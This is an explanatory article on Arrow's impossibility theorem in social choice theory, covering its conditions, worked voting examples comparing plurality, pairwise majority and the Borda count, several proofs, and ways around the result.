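# Arrow's impossibility theorem: its conditions and the ways around it

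## The task of combining many people's rankings

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into joint decisions. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved it in 1948, while he was a graduate student. It concerns procedures that take a ranking of some options from each of several people and return one ranking for the whole group. Good procedures are easy to find when there are only two options, but Arrow showed that with three or more, no procedure can accept every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid a dictator. A dictator is a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

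People disagree about what the theorem means. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes, that nobody can reasonably demand all of Arrow's conditions at once, so their incompatibility does not importantly limit what groups can decide. The economist Amartya Sen attributed the problem to relying on rankings alone, which he argued carry too little information for good social decisions.

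### People, options and profiles

The task starts with a fixed set of people and a fixed set of options. An option can be anything a group might have to choose, such as a candidate, a budget or a place to eat. Arrow's first example in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that announced the theorem, is a community choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war.

Each person ranks the options from better to worse. The ranking is complete, meaning that for any options x and y, the person holds x to be at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both, in which case the two tie. It is also transitive, meaning that someone who holds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, holds x at least as good as z. A person's reasons for the ranking do not matter. Arrow let people order options by what they themselves would consume, by their income relative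 to other people's, or by a belief in equality.

A profile is a list with one ranking for each person, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns each profile into a social preference or a choice. Its designer doesn't know in advance what people will prefer, so the rule needs an output for every possible profile. Three options allow 13 different rankings if ties count, so even three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Mathematically, a rule is the table that pairs every profile with an output, so two sets of instructions that produce the same table count as one rule.

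Arrow wanted the output to be a ranking too, not just a winner, because he expected a community to choose repeatedly, from options that could change each time. With a single social ranking, the community can settle every such choice by taking the highest-ranked option available.

### One group and three rules

Three familiar rules for combining rankings are plurality, pairwise majority and the Borda count. Under plurality, each person votes for one option, and the options are ranked by number of votes. Under pairwise majority, one option ranks above another when more people prefer it than prefer the other. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, gives options points for their places in each person's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second earns 1 and a third earns 0. The option with the most points ranks first.

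Now take 100 people with these rankings of options A, B and C:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

If everyone votes for their favourite, plurality gives A 40 votes, B 35 and C 25, so A wins.

The Borda count has a different winner, B, which gets 70 points from first places and 40 from second places, for a total of 110. A is close behind with 105, getting 80 from the 40 people who put it first and 25 from those who put it second. C gets 50 and 35, for a total of 85.

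Pairwise majority produces no winner here. Between A and B, 65 people prefer A and 35 prefer B. Between B and C, 75 prefer B and 25 prefer C. But between A and C, 60 prefer C and 40 prefer A, even though majorities prefer A to B and B to C. This is a majority cycle, in which each option loses to another.

The possibility of such cycles is called Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival, who published it in 1785. Each of the 100 people has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle because the three majorities consist of different people. The groups of 40 and 25 prefer A to B, the groups of 40 and 35 prefer B to C, and the groups of 35 and 25 prefer C to A. Each person belongs to exactly two of the three majorities.

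Because of the cycle, whichever option the group picks, at least 60 of the 100 voters would prefer the same other option. Any ranking of the three also goes against at least one majority. The plurality order, A then B then C, goes against the 60 who prefer C to A. The Borda order, B then A then C, goes against those 60 and also against the 65 who prefer A to B.

Taking the options two at a time doesn't help either, although Arrow pointed out that deliberative bodies do roughly this. His example was Congress choosing among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. If the 100 people vote on A against B first, A wins but then loses to C. If they start with B against C, the final winner is A, and if they start with C against A, it is B. As long as people vote for what they prefer, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so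 whoever sets the order can decide the outcome.

The rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a case with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate has the most first places, 8, and wins under plurality, though the other 13 voters all rank that candidate last. A second candidate beats each of the others head to head, by 13 to 8, 14 to 7 and 11 to 10. The candidate who loses that 11 to 10 vote wins the Borda count, with 44 points to the second candidate's 38.

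The relation between Borda points and head-to-head votes explains that last split. An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives across its pairwise contests. In the group of 100, B gets 35 votes against A and 75 against C, and 35 + 75 = 110. Both methods therefore use pairwise contests, but Condorcet counted how many an option wins, while Borda added up the votes, so a landslide in one contest can make up for a defeat in another. Scholars still argue about which of them was right.

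### Why only rankings go in

All three rules use ordinal information, which records the order in which a person ranks the options. Cardinal information also records how strongly the person prefers one option to another. The 40 people who put A first might barely notice if they got B instead, while the 35 who put B first might find A a disaster, but the table would not show this. The Borda count assigns points based only on places in the ranking, so the step from first to second is worth one point whether the person finds the difference trivial or enormous.

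The obvious remedy is to give each person's satisfaction with each option a number, called a utility, and add the numbers up. Arrow thought that the sum would be meaningless. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's ranking and choices from any set of options unchanged, but it can change which option has the highest total for the group. Adding utilities therefore requires a common unit for different people's satisfaction, and Arrow did not believe there was one. In *Social Choice and Individual Values*, the 1951 book that followed the paper, he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the neoclassical economics of the time.

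Arrow also picked up the habit of thinking in preference orderings from Harold Hotelling, an economist and statistician who taught him at Columbia University. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (1987), Arrow described Hotelling to Kelly as a very strong ordinalist and said that he himself mentally substituted a preference ordering for every utility function he met.

This restriction on the input is part of the theorem. When Arrow restated his result in the 1950 paper, he began with the premise that interpersonal comparisons are excluded. Someone who thinks such comparisons make sense, or who prefers to ask people for grades instead of rankings, can accept every step of his proof and still look for a good rule that uses this extra information.

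### How Arrow came to ask the question

Arrow first ran into a majority cycle while trying to write a different thesis, one meant to redo *Value and Capital*, a book of economic theory by John Hicks. Part of the work dealt with firms, and Albert Hart, an economist at Columbia, had pointed out to him that a firm can have many owners. Owners may have different expectations about the future and so want different investments. Arrow supposed that they would decide by a majority of shares, and after a couple of tries he saw that the firm's preferences need not be transitive. He thought somebody must already know this, and he recalled to Kelly that he saw it mainly as a nuisance that was spoiling his theory.

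Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation in California, where researchers were applying game theory to conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. Game theory gives each player a utility function derived from an individual's preferences, and the philosopher Olaf Helmer was uneasy about applying this to the Soviet Union, which is not an individual. Arrow replied that economists had dealt with the matter. Abram Bergson had described a "social welfare function" that ranks states of society by the welfare of their members. Helmer asked Arrow to write up an explanation.

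Arrow wanted to start from people's orderings, and the natural way to combine those was pairwise majority, which he already knew would lead to trouble. He thought he only had to be more ingenious, so he tried other rules. He was fairly sure these included the Borda count, which he knew as a method clubs used, without knowing it was Borda's. None of them worked, and within weeks he had proved that none could. In the abstract of a seminar at the University of Lausanne, the historian Herrade Igersheim dates the resulting RAND report to 26 September 1948. Arrow first called his result an impossibility theorem, but the economist Tjalling Koopmans, his superior at the Cowles Commission, found that too pessimistic, so Arrow called it a "Possibility Theorem" in the 1950 paper.

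There are too many possible rules to examine one at a time. With three people and three options there are 2,197 profiles, and a rule can assign any of 13 social rankings to each, so the number of possible rules is 13 to the power of 2,197, which has 2,448 digits. Condorcet, Borda and their successors had studied the properties of particular rules. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them.

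Arrow adopted one of the properties almost without noticing. He told Kelly that in all his attempts he had compared options using only people's preferences among the options under consideration, because that seemed natural, and that he might have been more disturbed had he realised how crucial this was. This restriction became the condition that critics of the theorem dispute most.

### Why two options are easy

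The same method gives a much happier result when there are only two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule with four properties:

- It gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
- It treats people alike: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same (anonymity).
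- It treats the options alike: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses (neutrality).
- It responds to support: if x is winning or tied, and someone moves towards x while nobody moves away, then x wins (positive responsiveness).

*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009) sets out May's framework, in which a person may prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent. Because the rule treats people alike, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal and everyone reverses their vote, the numbers are still equal, so the result must stay the same. By neutrality it must also reverse, so the result can only be a tie. If x instead leads by three votes and three of its supporters become indifferent, the result is again a tie. When those three return to x one at a time, the first breaks the tie in favour of x, and the other two cannot undo that. So x wins whenever it has more votes,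 which is majority rule.

When three people each vote for one of two options, there are 8 combinations of votes and 3 possible results for each, so there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Only majority rule meets all of May's conditions, and every other rule violates at least one. A dictatorship and a vote weighted by shareholding do not treat people alike. A jury that needs ten votes out of twelve to convict, and otherwise acquits, does not treat the two verdicts alike, and most people think it shouldn't. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for either side violates positive responsiveness, because a single extra vote may not break a deadlock.

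With two options, plurality, pairwise majority and the Borda count are the same rule, because putting an option first is the same as preferring it to the other. Cycles are also impossible, since they need at least three options. With a third option, the rules can give different results. Plurality and the Borda count still treat all people alike and all options alike, so those two demands no longer single out majority rule. May's argument still supports a majority vote on A against B when nothing else is at stake, and equally on B against C and on C against A, but the results of those three votes among the 100 people do not form a ranking.

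## Arrow's conditions and how to test a rule against them

Each of Arrow's conditions is a property that a rule either has or lacks, so anyone can check a rule against them. Most of the literature calls the conditions axioms, but Arrow called them value judgments and accepted that people could dispute them.

Some notation makes the conditions exact. The people are numbered from 1 to n. x Rᵢ y means that person i holds x to be at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means that i strictly prefers x to y, that is, x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not. A profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ), which the rule turns into a social preference R, with strict part P. If the same people had different preferences, their profile would be (R′₁, …, R′ₙ), and the rule would turn it into R′.

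| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible profile | The rule gives an R for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of rankings |
| Social ordering | The social preference is always a ranking | For all x, y and z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
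| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The social comparison of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y | If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always become society's | There is no i such that, for every profile and all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y |

Two rankings "agree on x and y" when both put x above y, both put y above x, or both have a tie.

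Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

The list took this form only in the 1963 edition of Arrow's book. Arrow's 1950 paper had two other conditions in place of weak Pareto. The first was that if an option rises in some people's rankings and nothing else changes, it must not drop below an option it used to beat. The second was that no social preference may be imposed, meaning that for any x and y, some profile must lead society to prefer x to y. Together with independence, these imply weak Pareto. By the second condition, there is a profile in which society prefers x to y. If x moves to the top of everyone's ranking, the first condition requires society to still prefer x to y, and now everyone does too. By independence, society must then prefer x to y in every other profile where everyone does.

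### Arrow's reasons, and some doubts

Arrow asked for an unrestricted domain because the designer doesn't know people's tastes in advance. Sometimes, though, the designer knows something about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if selfish people are dividing a pie, none of them will want a smaller slice, so the rule needn't cover that case. Arrow said much the same himself. Restricting the domain is harder to justify in voting because, as Holliday and Kelley (2022) observe in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, a constitution can hardly throw out all the ballots whenever they jointly fail some mathematical test.

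Arrow first defended the social ordering condition by arguing that a society needs a ranking if its choices are to be rational. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this applies a standard for individuals to groups. In the 1963 edition, Arrow gave a different reason. If social preference is transitive, the final choice doesn't depend on the path taken to reach it. He was worried about cases like the example of the 100 people, where whoever set the order of the votes could pick the winner. But a weaker requirement than a full ranking would also prevent this.

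Arrow thought that only a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want" could oppose weak Pareto. In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that, under an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto conflicts with the idea that each person has a private sphere in which their own preference should settle the matter.

Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He wrote that one should surely cross out the dead candidate's name and choose among the others using what people said about them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that the condition also rules out considering options that nobody would call irrelevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have required comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush without regard to what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

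Arrow required non-dictatorship because he was looking for collective methods of choice, and one person deciding everything is not collective. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, but his definition of a dictator also fits people with no power at all.

### Independence compares two profiles

Three people can produce 2,197 profiles with three options. Checking whether the social preference contains a cycle or contradicts a unanimous preference takes only one profile and its result. Finding a breach of independence requires comparing profiles, because the condition only says that certain profiles must have matching results.

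Of the 13 rankings open to each person, 5 put A above B, 5 put B above A and 3 rank them equally. If the first two people prefer A to B and the third prefers B to A, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible profiles, which differ only in where people put C. Independence requires the social comparison of A and B to be the same in all 125.

The independence condition greatly reduces the number of possible rules. Three people can rank A and B in 27 ways, since each can prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent. A rule that meets independence therefore needs only 27 entries for each of the three pairs of options, or 81 entries. Each entry has three possible results, so there are 3 to the power of 81 possible tables, a number with 39 digits. Without the condition, the number of possible rules has 2,448 digits. A table's results for the three pairs must also never form a cycle.

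Arrow's independence condition counts indifference as part of how people feel about a pair. Some authors use a stricter version, which treats two profiles as alike whenever the same people hold x to be at least as good as y. Under that version, a profile in which everyone strictly prefers a reform to the status quo is like one in which everyone is indifferent, so a group could not adopt the reform when everyone wants it and keep the status quo when everyone is indifferent. Arrow's condition allows this because it treats the two profiles as different.

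### Running the test

To test a rule:

1. Give it awkward profiles, including some with ties, and see whether it always produces a result (unrestricted domain).
2. Give it the rankings of the 100 people and look for a cycle in the result (social ordering).
3. Give it a profile in which everyone prefers x to y, and check that society strictly prefers x (weak Pareto).
4. Pick two options and move a third up or down in people's rankings, leaving everyone's view of the first two alone. If the social comparison of the two changes, the rule breaches independence.
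5. For each person, look for a profile in which that person strictly prefers x to y and society does not (non-dictatorship).

In the first four steps, a single failure shows that the rule violates the condition, but showing that the rule satisfies it requires an argument that no profile could produce a failure. In the last step, one profile is enough to show that a person is not a dictator, but showing that someone is a dictator requires an argument about all profiles.

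Pairwise majority always produces a social preference, but with the 100 people that preference is a cycle, so the rule fails social ordering. It meets weak Pareto, because if all n people prefer x to y, the vote is n to 0. It also meets independence, because the vote between x and y depends only on how people rank x against y. If the rule returned no result whenever a cycle occurred, it would avoid cycles but fail unrestricted domain.

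The Borda count never produces a cycle, because it orders options by their points and numbers cannot go round in a circle. (If people have ties, the tied options can share the points for their places.) It meets weak Pareto too, since an option that everyone puts above another collects more points from every person. To test independence, start with the original totals of 110 for B, 105 for A and 85 for C. Now let the 35 people who ranked B over C over A swap their last two options, so that they rank B over A over C. All 35 still prefer B to A, and the other 65 still prefer A to B. Yet the totals become:

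- A: 80 + 35 + 25 = 140
- B: 40 + 70 = 110
- C: 50

A has overtaken B, although nobody has changed their mind about whether they prefer A to B. A would have overtaken B even if only six of the 35 had changed their rankings, because it would then have had 111 points.

Arrow's own example against this method has three voters and four candidates, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z has 8. If y drops out, x and z tie, even though every voter ranked y below x. This compares an election among four candidates with an election among three, whereas the condition compares two profiles over the same options. The example can be fixed by keeping y on the ballot and having the first two voters move it to last place. Then x and z have 10 points each, although no voter has changed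 how they rank x against z.

Plurality fails the same step. Among the 100 people, A leads B by 40 votes to 35. If six of A's supporters move C to the top and rank C over A over B, they still prefer A to B, but B now leads A by 35 to 34. Plurality also fails weak Pareto when used to rank all the options. If everyone ranks A over B over C, then B and C tie at zero votes, although everyone prefers B to C. This failure doesn't affect a group that only needs a winner, because at least one person ranks the winner first, so no other option can be preferred to it by everyone.

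None of these three rules has a dictator. They treat people alike, so if one person were a dictator, everyone would be, which is impossible because two people with opposite preferences cannot both get their way. Looking at a single profile is not enough to identify a dictator. With the 100 people, plurality's social ranking of A over B over C is the same ranking that 40 of them hold, but that does not make any of them a dictator. The social choice theorist Aanund Hylland pointed out that such a match need not mean anything is wrong, since someone in a democratic process can happen to be on the winning side every time.

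The last two rules are simpler. The first imposes a fixed ranking, say A over B over C, whatever people prefer. It always gives a ranking, and that ranking stays the same when people move a third option. It has no dictator either, because A ranks above C even when any given person prefers C. But it fails weak Pareto when everyone prefers C to A. Arrow associated rules like this with Plato's tradition, in which the social good exists apart from what anybody wants.

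The second rule copies one person's ranking. That ranking is complete and transitive, it agrees with every unanimous preference, and its comparison of x and y depends only on how that person ranks x against y. The rule therefore meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

| Rule | Unrestricted domain | Social ordering | Weak Pareto | Independence | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
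| Pairwise majority | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Borda count | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Plurality | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Fixed ranking | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Copying one person | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |

A rule gets a "Fails" if it violates the condition in even one case, however rare in practice. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, simulated elections with three to six options and up to 10,000 voters to compare how likely 13 rules were to violate Arrow's conditions. Someone choosing a rule may well care more about those frequencies than about the table, in which the Borda count and copying one person both have exactly one failure.

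### How little it takes to be a dictator

In *Interpreting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Usher (2017) writes that a dictator in Arrow's sense is "merely a voter who gets his way", someone whose vote always matches the outcome. A real dictator remains one even after abstaining or voting for the opposition. Usher would rather call the non-dictatorship condition "diversity".

Arrow's dictator always prevails when he or she strictly prefers one option to another, but other people can decide the ranking when the dictator is indifferent. Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, describes a rule that follows one person's strict preferences and uses the Borda count whenever that person is indifferent. If that person is indifferent between most options, everyone else has a lot of influence. The rule still has a dictator,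 and the Borda count makes it violate independence too.

A member can also meet the definition of a dictator without influencing the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Zelig, the hero of Woody Allen's 1983 film of that name, who has no preferences of his own and takes on those of whoever is nearby. If Zelig sits on a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority, he adopts the ranking of the member sitting closest to him. Whenever he strictly prefers x to y, so does that member, and x wins by at least two votes to one. Zelig is therefore a dictator under the definition, although the committee votes in the ordinary way and he is the only member who never influences it.

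Zelig can exist only because the domain is restricted. The committee might face 325 distinct profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* gives the number as 13² × 2 = 338 because it counts the 13 profiles in which all three members have the same ranking twice. An unrestricted domain has 2,197 profiles, including 1,872 in which Zelig's ranking differs from both of the others. A dictator must then prevail even when everyone else holds the opposite preference, which is much closer to what the word "dictator" suggests.

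A dictator's preferences may often resemble other people's. Tangian (2014), in *Dictatorship and Democracy*, introduced measures of how well a dictator represents society and showed that there are always some dictators who are more representative than not. This helps little in designing a rule, because the designer has to choose the dictator before anyone's preferences are known.

### Dropping weak Pareto

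The fixed ranking fails only weak Pareto, so we can ask whether dropping that condition would allow any better rules. There can be reasons to drop it. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* describes a society with one member whose opinions everyone else finds unacceptable, so whenever that person prefers a to b, society prefers b to a. If everyone prefers c to d, society therefore prefers d to c.

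The person in this example is an inverse dictator, someone whose every strict preference society reverses. Murakami proved in 1968 that, when there are at least three options, a rule has either a dictator or an inverse dictator if it meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, independence and one further condition. The further condition is that for any two options x and y, some profile leads society to strictly prefer x to y.

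Robert Wilson proved a similar theorem in 1972. He required only that, for any x and y, there is some profile in which society ranks x at least as high as y. This allows one more kind of rule, which declares all options tied in every profile. Holliday and Kelley showed in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice* that the two sets of assumptions are equivalent once the all-ties rule is excluded, although authors after Wilson had described his result as the stronger of the two.

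Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, identified every rule that meets social ordering and independence when society may also rule out some preferences in advance. The result covers the case where neither people nor society have ties. Each of these rules divides the options into blocks and puts the blocks in an order that no vote can change. Within a block of three or more options, the rule copies or reverses one person's ranking. Within a block of two, it can use any method that doesn't always give the same result, including majority vote.

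The 100 people could, for example, always put C last and vote on A against B. A would win by 65 votes to 35, so the group's ranking would be A, B, C. No one would be a dictator, and there could never be a cycle because the majority vote would decide only between A and B. But C would stay last even if all 100 people ranked it first.

If no block order is imposed, so that any option can beat any other in some profile, all the options form a single block. With n people, exactly 2n rules then qualify, each of which either copies or reverses one person's ranking. Three people with strict rankings of three options have 216 profiles, so there are 6^216 possible rules, a number with 169 digits, and six of those rules qualify.

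Mossel also studied how often the rules not on his list must produce a cycle. If n people each pick one of the six strict rankings at random, there are 6 to the power of n equally likely profiles. A rule that meets independence and weak Pareto and has no dictator must produce a cycle in at least one of them. For 100 people, the minimum chance this guarantees is less than one in 10 to the power of 77, so cycles could still be extremely rare in large groups. Mossel's follow-up work ruled this out for random rankings when a rule meets independence and differs by more than a given amount from every rule on his list. The chance that such a rule produces a cycle stays above a fixed minimum, however many people take part.

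## Why no rule passes: the proof, and the case of infinitely many people

To prove Arrow's theorem, we show that any rule that meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. The classic way to do this is to look at the power of groups. A group is decisive over x against y if society strictly prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does, whatever other people prefer. A group is decisive if it is decisive over every pair of options, in either order. A dictator is a decisive group with one member.

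Weak Pareto makes the whole population a decisive group. The proof shows that this group contains smaller and smaller decisive groups, down to a single person.

### From one win to power over every pair

Suppose in one profile everyone in a group G prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and society prefers x to y. By independence, society prefers x to y in every profile where people divide over x and y in the same way. So far, this shows only that G decides this one pair when everyone else disagrees with G.

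Let z be a third option. Suppose everyone in G ranks x above y and y above z. Everyone else ranks y above both x and z, and ranks x against z however they like.

1. Society prefers x to y, because people divide over this pair as they did before (independence).
2. Society prefers y to z, because everyone does (weak Pareto).
3. Society therefore prefers x to z (social ordering).
4. The people outside G could have ranked x and z in any way, and the position of y has no bearing on that comparison. So society prefers x to z in every profile where everyone in G does (independence).

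This makes G decisive over x against z. A similar argument shows that G is also decisive over z against y. Everyone in G ranks z above x and x above y, and everyone else ranks both z and y above x. Society prefers z to x because everyone does, and x to y because G prevails on that pair, so it prefers z to y.

Each argument swaps one option in the pair for a third. If a group is decisive for x against y, these swaps show that it is also decisive for x against z, then for y against z, and then for y against x. Further swaps extend this to every other pair. The literature calls this the "spread of decisiveness" or the "contagion lemma" (Eastaugh, 2023, *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*). A group that prevails against everyone else on a single pair in a single profile is therefore decisive over every pair.

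### Splitting a decisive group

The next step uses the cycle among the 100 people, of whom 40 rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B. Suppose that the 65 people who prefer A to B are a decisive group. Society must then prefer A to B. It must also compare A with C, and there are two possibilities:

- Society prefers A to C. Only the 40 agree with this, and the other 60 all prefer C to A. The 40 have prevailed against everyone else, so they are decisive.
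- Society ranks C at least as high as A. Since A is above B, C must be above B too. Only the 25 agree with this, and the other 75 all prefer B to C. So the 25 are decisive.

Either way, the 65 contain a smaller decisive group. Pairwise majority followed all three majorities and produced a cycle. A rule that always gives a ranking can't follow all three, so if it follows the 65, it has to overrule either the 60 or the 75, and that is enough to make a smaller group decisive.

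If a decisive group of two or more people is divided into two parts, whatever their sizes, one of the parts must be decisive. To prove this, we give one part the ranking A, B, C, the other part C, A, B, and everyone outside the group B, C, A.

If all 100 people are split into two groups of 50, one of those groups is decisive. Splitting the decisive group in half each time, as evenly as possible, leaves a decisive group of 25, then of at most 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. After at most seven splits, a single person is decisive, and that person is a dictator. The same argument works for any finite number of people, which proves the theorem.

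Each way around the theorem stops this argument at a particular point:

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Makes the rule give a result for every profile the proof uses | The cyclic profile may never arise, so a decisive group need not split |
| Social ordering | Lets two social comparisons settle a third | If C ties with A and A beats B, C need not beat B, so the splitting can stop at a group of several people |
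| Weak Pareto | Makes the whole population decisive and helps power spread between pairs | There may be no decisive group to start from |
| Independence | Carries a result from one profile to others | A group that prevails once may lose the next time |
| Three or more options | Provides the third option z | Majority rule meets all the conditions |
| Finitely many people | Brings the splitting to an end | The splitting can go on forever |

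### A proof that finds the dictator

A different proof, from Geanakoplos's *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005), finds the dictator by changing one person's ranking at a time. It begins with a profile in which everyone puts B last, so society must put B last too. Each person in turn then moves B to the top of their ranking. Once everyone has done so, society must put B first, so at some point one person's move lifts B off the bottom of the social ranking.

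B must go to the top when this happens. If it didn't, some option, say A, would be at least as high as B, and B would be at least as high as another option, say C. Now suppose everyone moves C above A. Because each person has B either first or last, they can do this without changing how they rank B against A or C. By independence, society still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so it ranks A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so this contradicts weak Pareto.

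Under the Borda count, B can rise in stages instead of jumping from last place to first. If 100 people all rank A over C and, one at a time, move B from last place to first, B reaches second place in the social ranking with the 34th person and first place with the 67th. This is possible because the Borda count violates independence.

The person whose move makes B jump dictates between A and C. Suppose this person ranks A over B and B over C, while everyone earlier in the line still ranks B first and everyone later still ranks B last. The others can rank A against C as they please. Everyone ranks A against B as they did just before the jump, when society ranked B last, so society prefers A to B. Everyone ranks B against C as they did just after the jump, when society ranked B first, so society prefers B to C. Society therefore prefers A to C, however the others rank the two.

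The same is true of every pair that doesn't include B. Repeating the procedure with C as the option that moves gives a person who dictates between A and B. It has to be the same person, because the jump changed society's ranking of A and B when nobody else had changed theirs.

This procedure finds the dictator of any rule that meets the four conditions, with at most 100 changes for 100 people. But this proof also needs a finite population, because the line has to end.

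### What other recent proofs add

Geanakoplos also proved that when nobody ranks two options equally, a rule that meets the four conditions must treat every pair of options the same way. One table therefore describes the whole rule by listing the social result for each way people can vote on a pair.

Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, completes the proof from such a table in a few lines. Call a vote for A over B, B over C or C over A "forward", and the opposite votes "backward". A person's three votes form a ranking unless all three are forward or all three are backward. Suppose the table responds to at least two people, Ann and Bob. Then the others can vote on A against B so that Ann's vote decides the result, and on B against C so that Bob's does. On C against A, let Ann vote in the opposite direction to her vote on B against C, and everyone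 else in the opposite direction to their vote on A against B. Everyone then has a ranking, whichever way Ann votes on A against B and Bob votes on B against C. The result on C against A is fixed, and Ann and Bob can each make another result go in the same direction. The three results then form a cycle, so the table can respond to only one person. By weak Pareto, it must copy that person's vote.

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni 2024) lists all the possible tables for three people. They can vote on a pair in eight ways. Weak Pareto settles the two unanimous votes, and reversing everyone's vote has to reverse the result, so only three entries are left to choose, which gives eight tables. Three are dictatorships. The other five are majority rule, a minority rule that sides with whoever is outvoted, and three rules that each contradict a particular person unless everyone agrees.

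Each of these five rules produces a cycle for some set of rankings. For example, one rule contradicts the first person unless everyone agrees. Suppose the first person ranks C over B over A, the second ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. Society then prefers A to B and B to C because the first person has the opposite preferences, and it prefers C to A because everyone does.

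There are 128 tables for four people and more than two billion for six. D'Antoni gives a procedure that finds a cycle for any table that isn't a dictatorship, without listing them all. It starts with a smallest group that can win against everyone else. If the group is one person, that person must lose some other vote, and those two results form a cycle with a unanimous one. If the group has several members, the procedure splits it, much as the proof above split the 65. For majority rule among seven people, the result is that three rank B over C over A, two rank A over C over B, one ranks C over A over B, and one ranks A over B over C. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 4 to 3.

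Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended this method to rankings with ties and proved the stronger result that if a rule meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence and has no dictator, some profile produces a cycle that runs through every option. This matters to a group that only wants a winner. If only three of ten options form a cycle, one of the other seven might still beat everything else, but no option can if the cycle includes all ten. For example, if we replace B in the rankings of the 100 people with two options, B1 and B2, that everyone ranks next to each other in that order, majorities prefer A to B1, B1 to B2, B2 to C and C to A, so the cycle grows from three options to four.

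In *Dictatorial profiles* (October 2026), Bonifacio proves the theorem by examining one profile at a time. Bonifacio calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if society's ranking is the same as somebody's and nobody with a different ranking can change it alone. Even a rule without a dictator can have such profiles. For example, the profile of the 100 people is dictatorial for plurality, because 40 of them share the social ranking of A over B over C and the leads are too large for one person to overturn. Bonifacio shows that a rule has a dictator exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial. This result doesn't require independence or weak Pareto. If any profile is not dictatorial, independence makes it possible to turn that profile into one where society contradicts a unanimous preference, which violates weak Pareto.

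The smallest case of the theorem, with two people and three options, also has a geometric proof. In *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2022) draw each of the six strict rankings as a triangle whose corners are its three pairwise comparisons. Two triangles share an edge if swapping two neighbouring options turns one ranking into the other. The six triangles form a ring with a hole at either end, and the holes correspond to the two possible cycles. The 36 profiles form a larger surface, and a rule maps each profile to a triangle of the ring. The proof counts how many times closed curves wind around a hole, and only dictatorships are consistent with that count. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol also show that the theorem for this small case implies the theorem for every larger one.

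In 2009, Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin reduced the theorem to the case of two people and three options and checked that case by computer. In the same year, Tobias Nipkow published two of Geanakoplos's proofs in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle could check step by step. The theorem is not in doubt, but more proofs may still be useful. Lara, Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol point out that there is no complete description of the restricted domains on which Arrow's other conditions can all be met, and they think that different proofs can help with this problem.

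### Infinitely many people

If the population is infinite, the proof can keep narrowing a decisive group to smaller decisive groups that are still infinite. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules for infinite populations meet all of Arrow's conditions. Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof.

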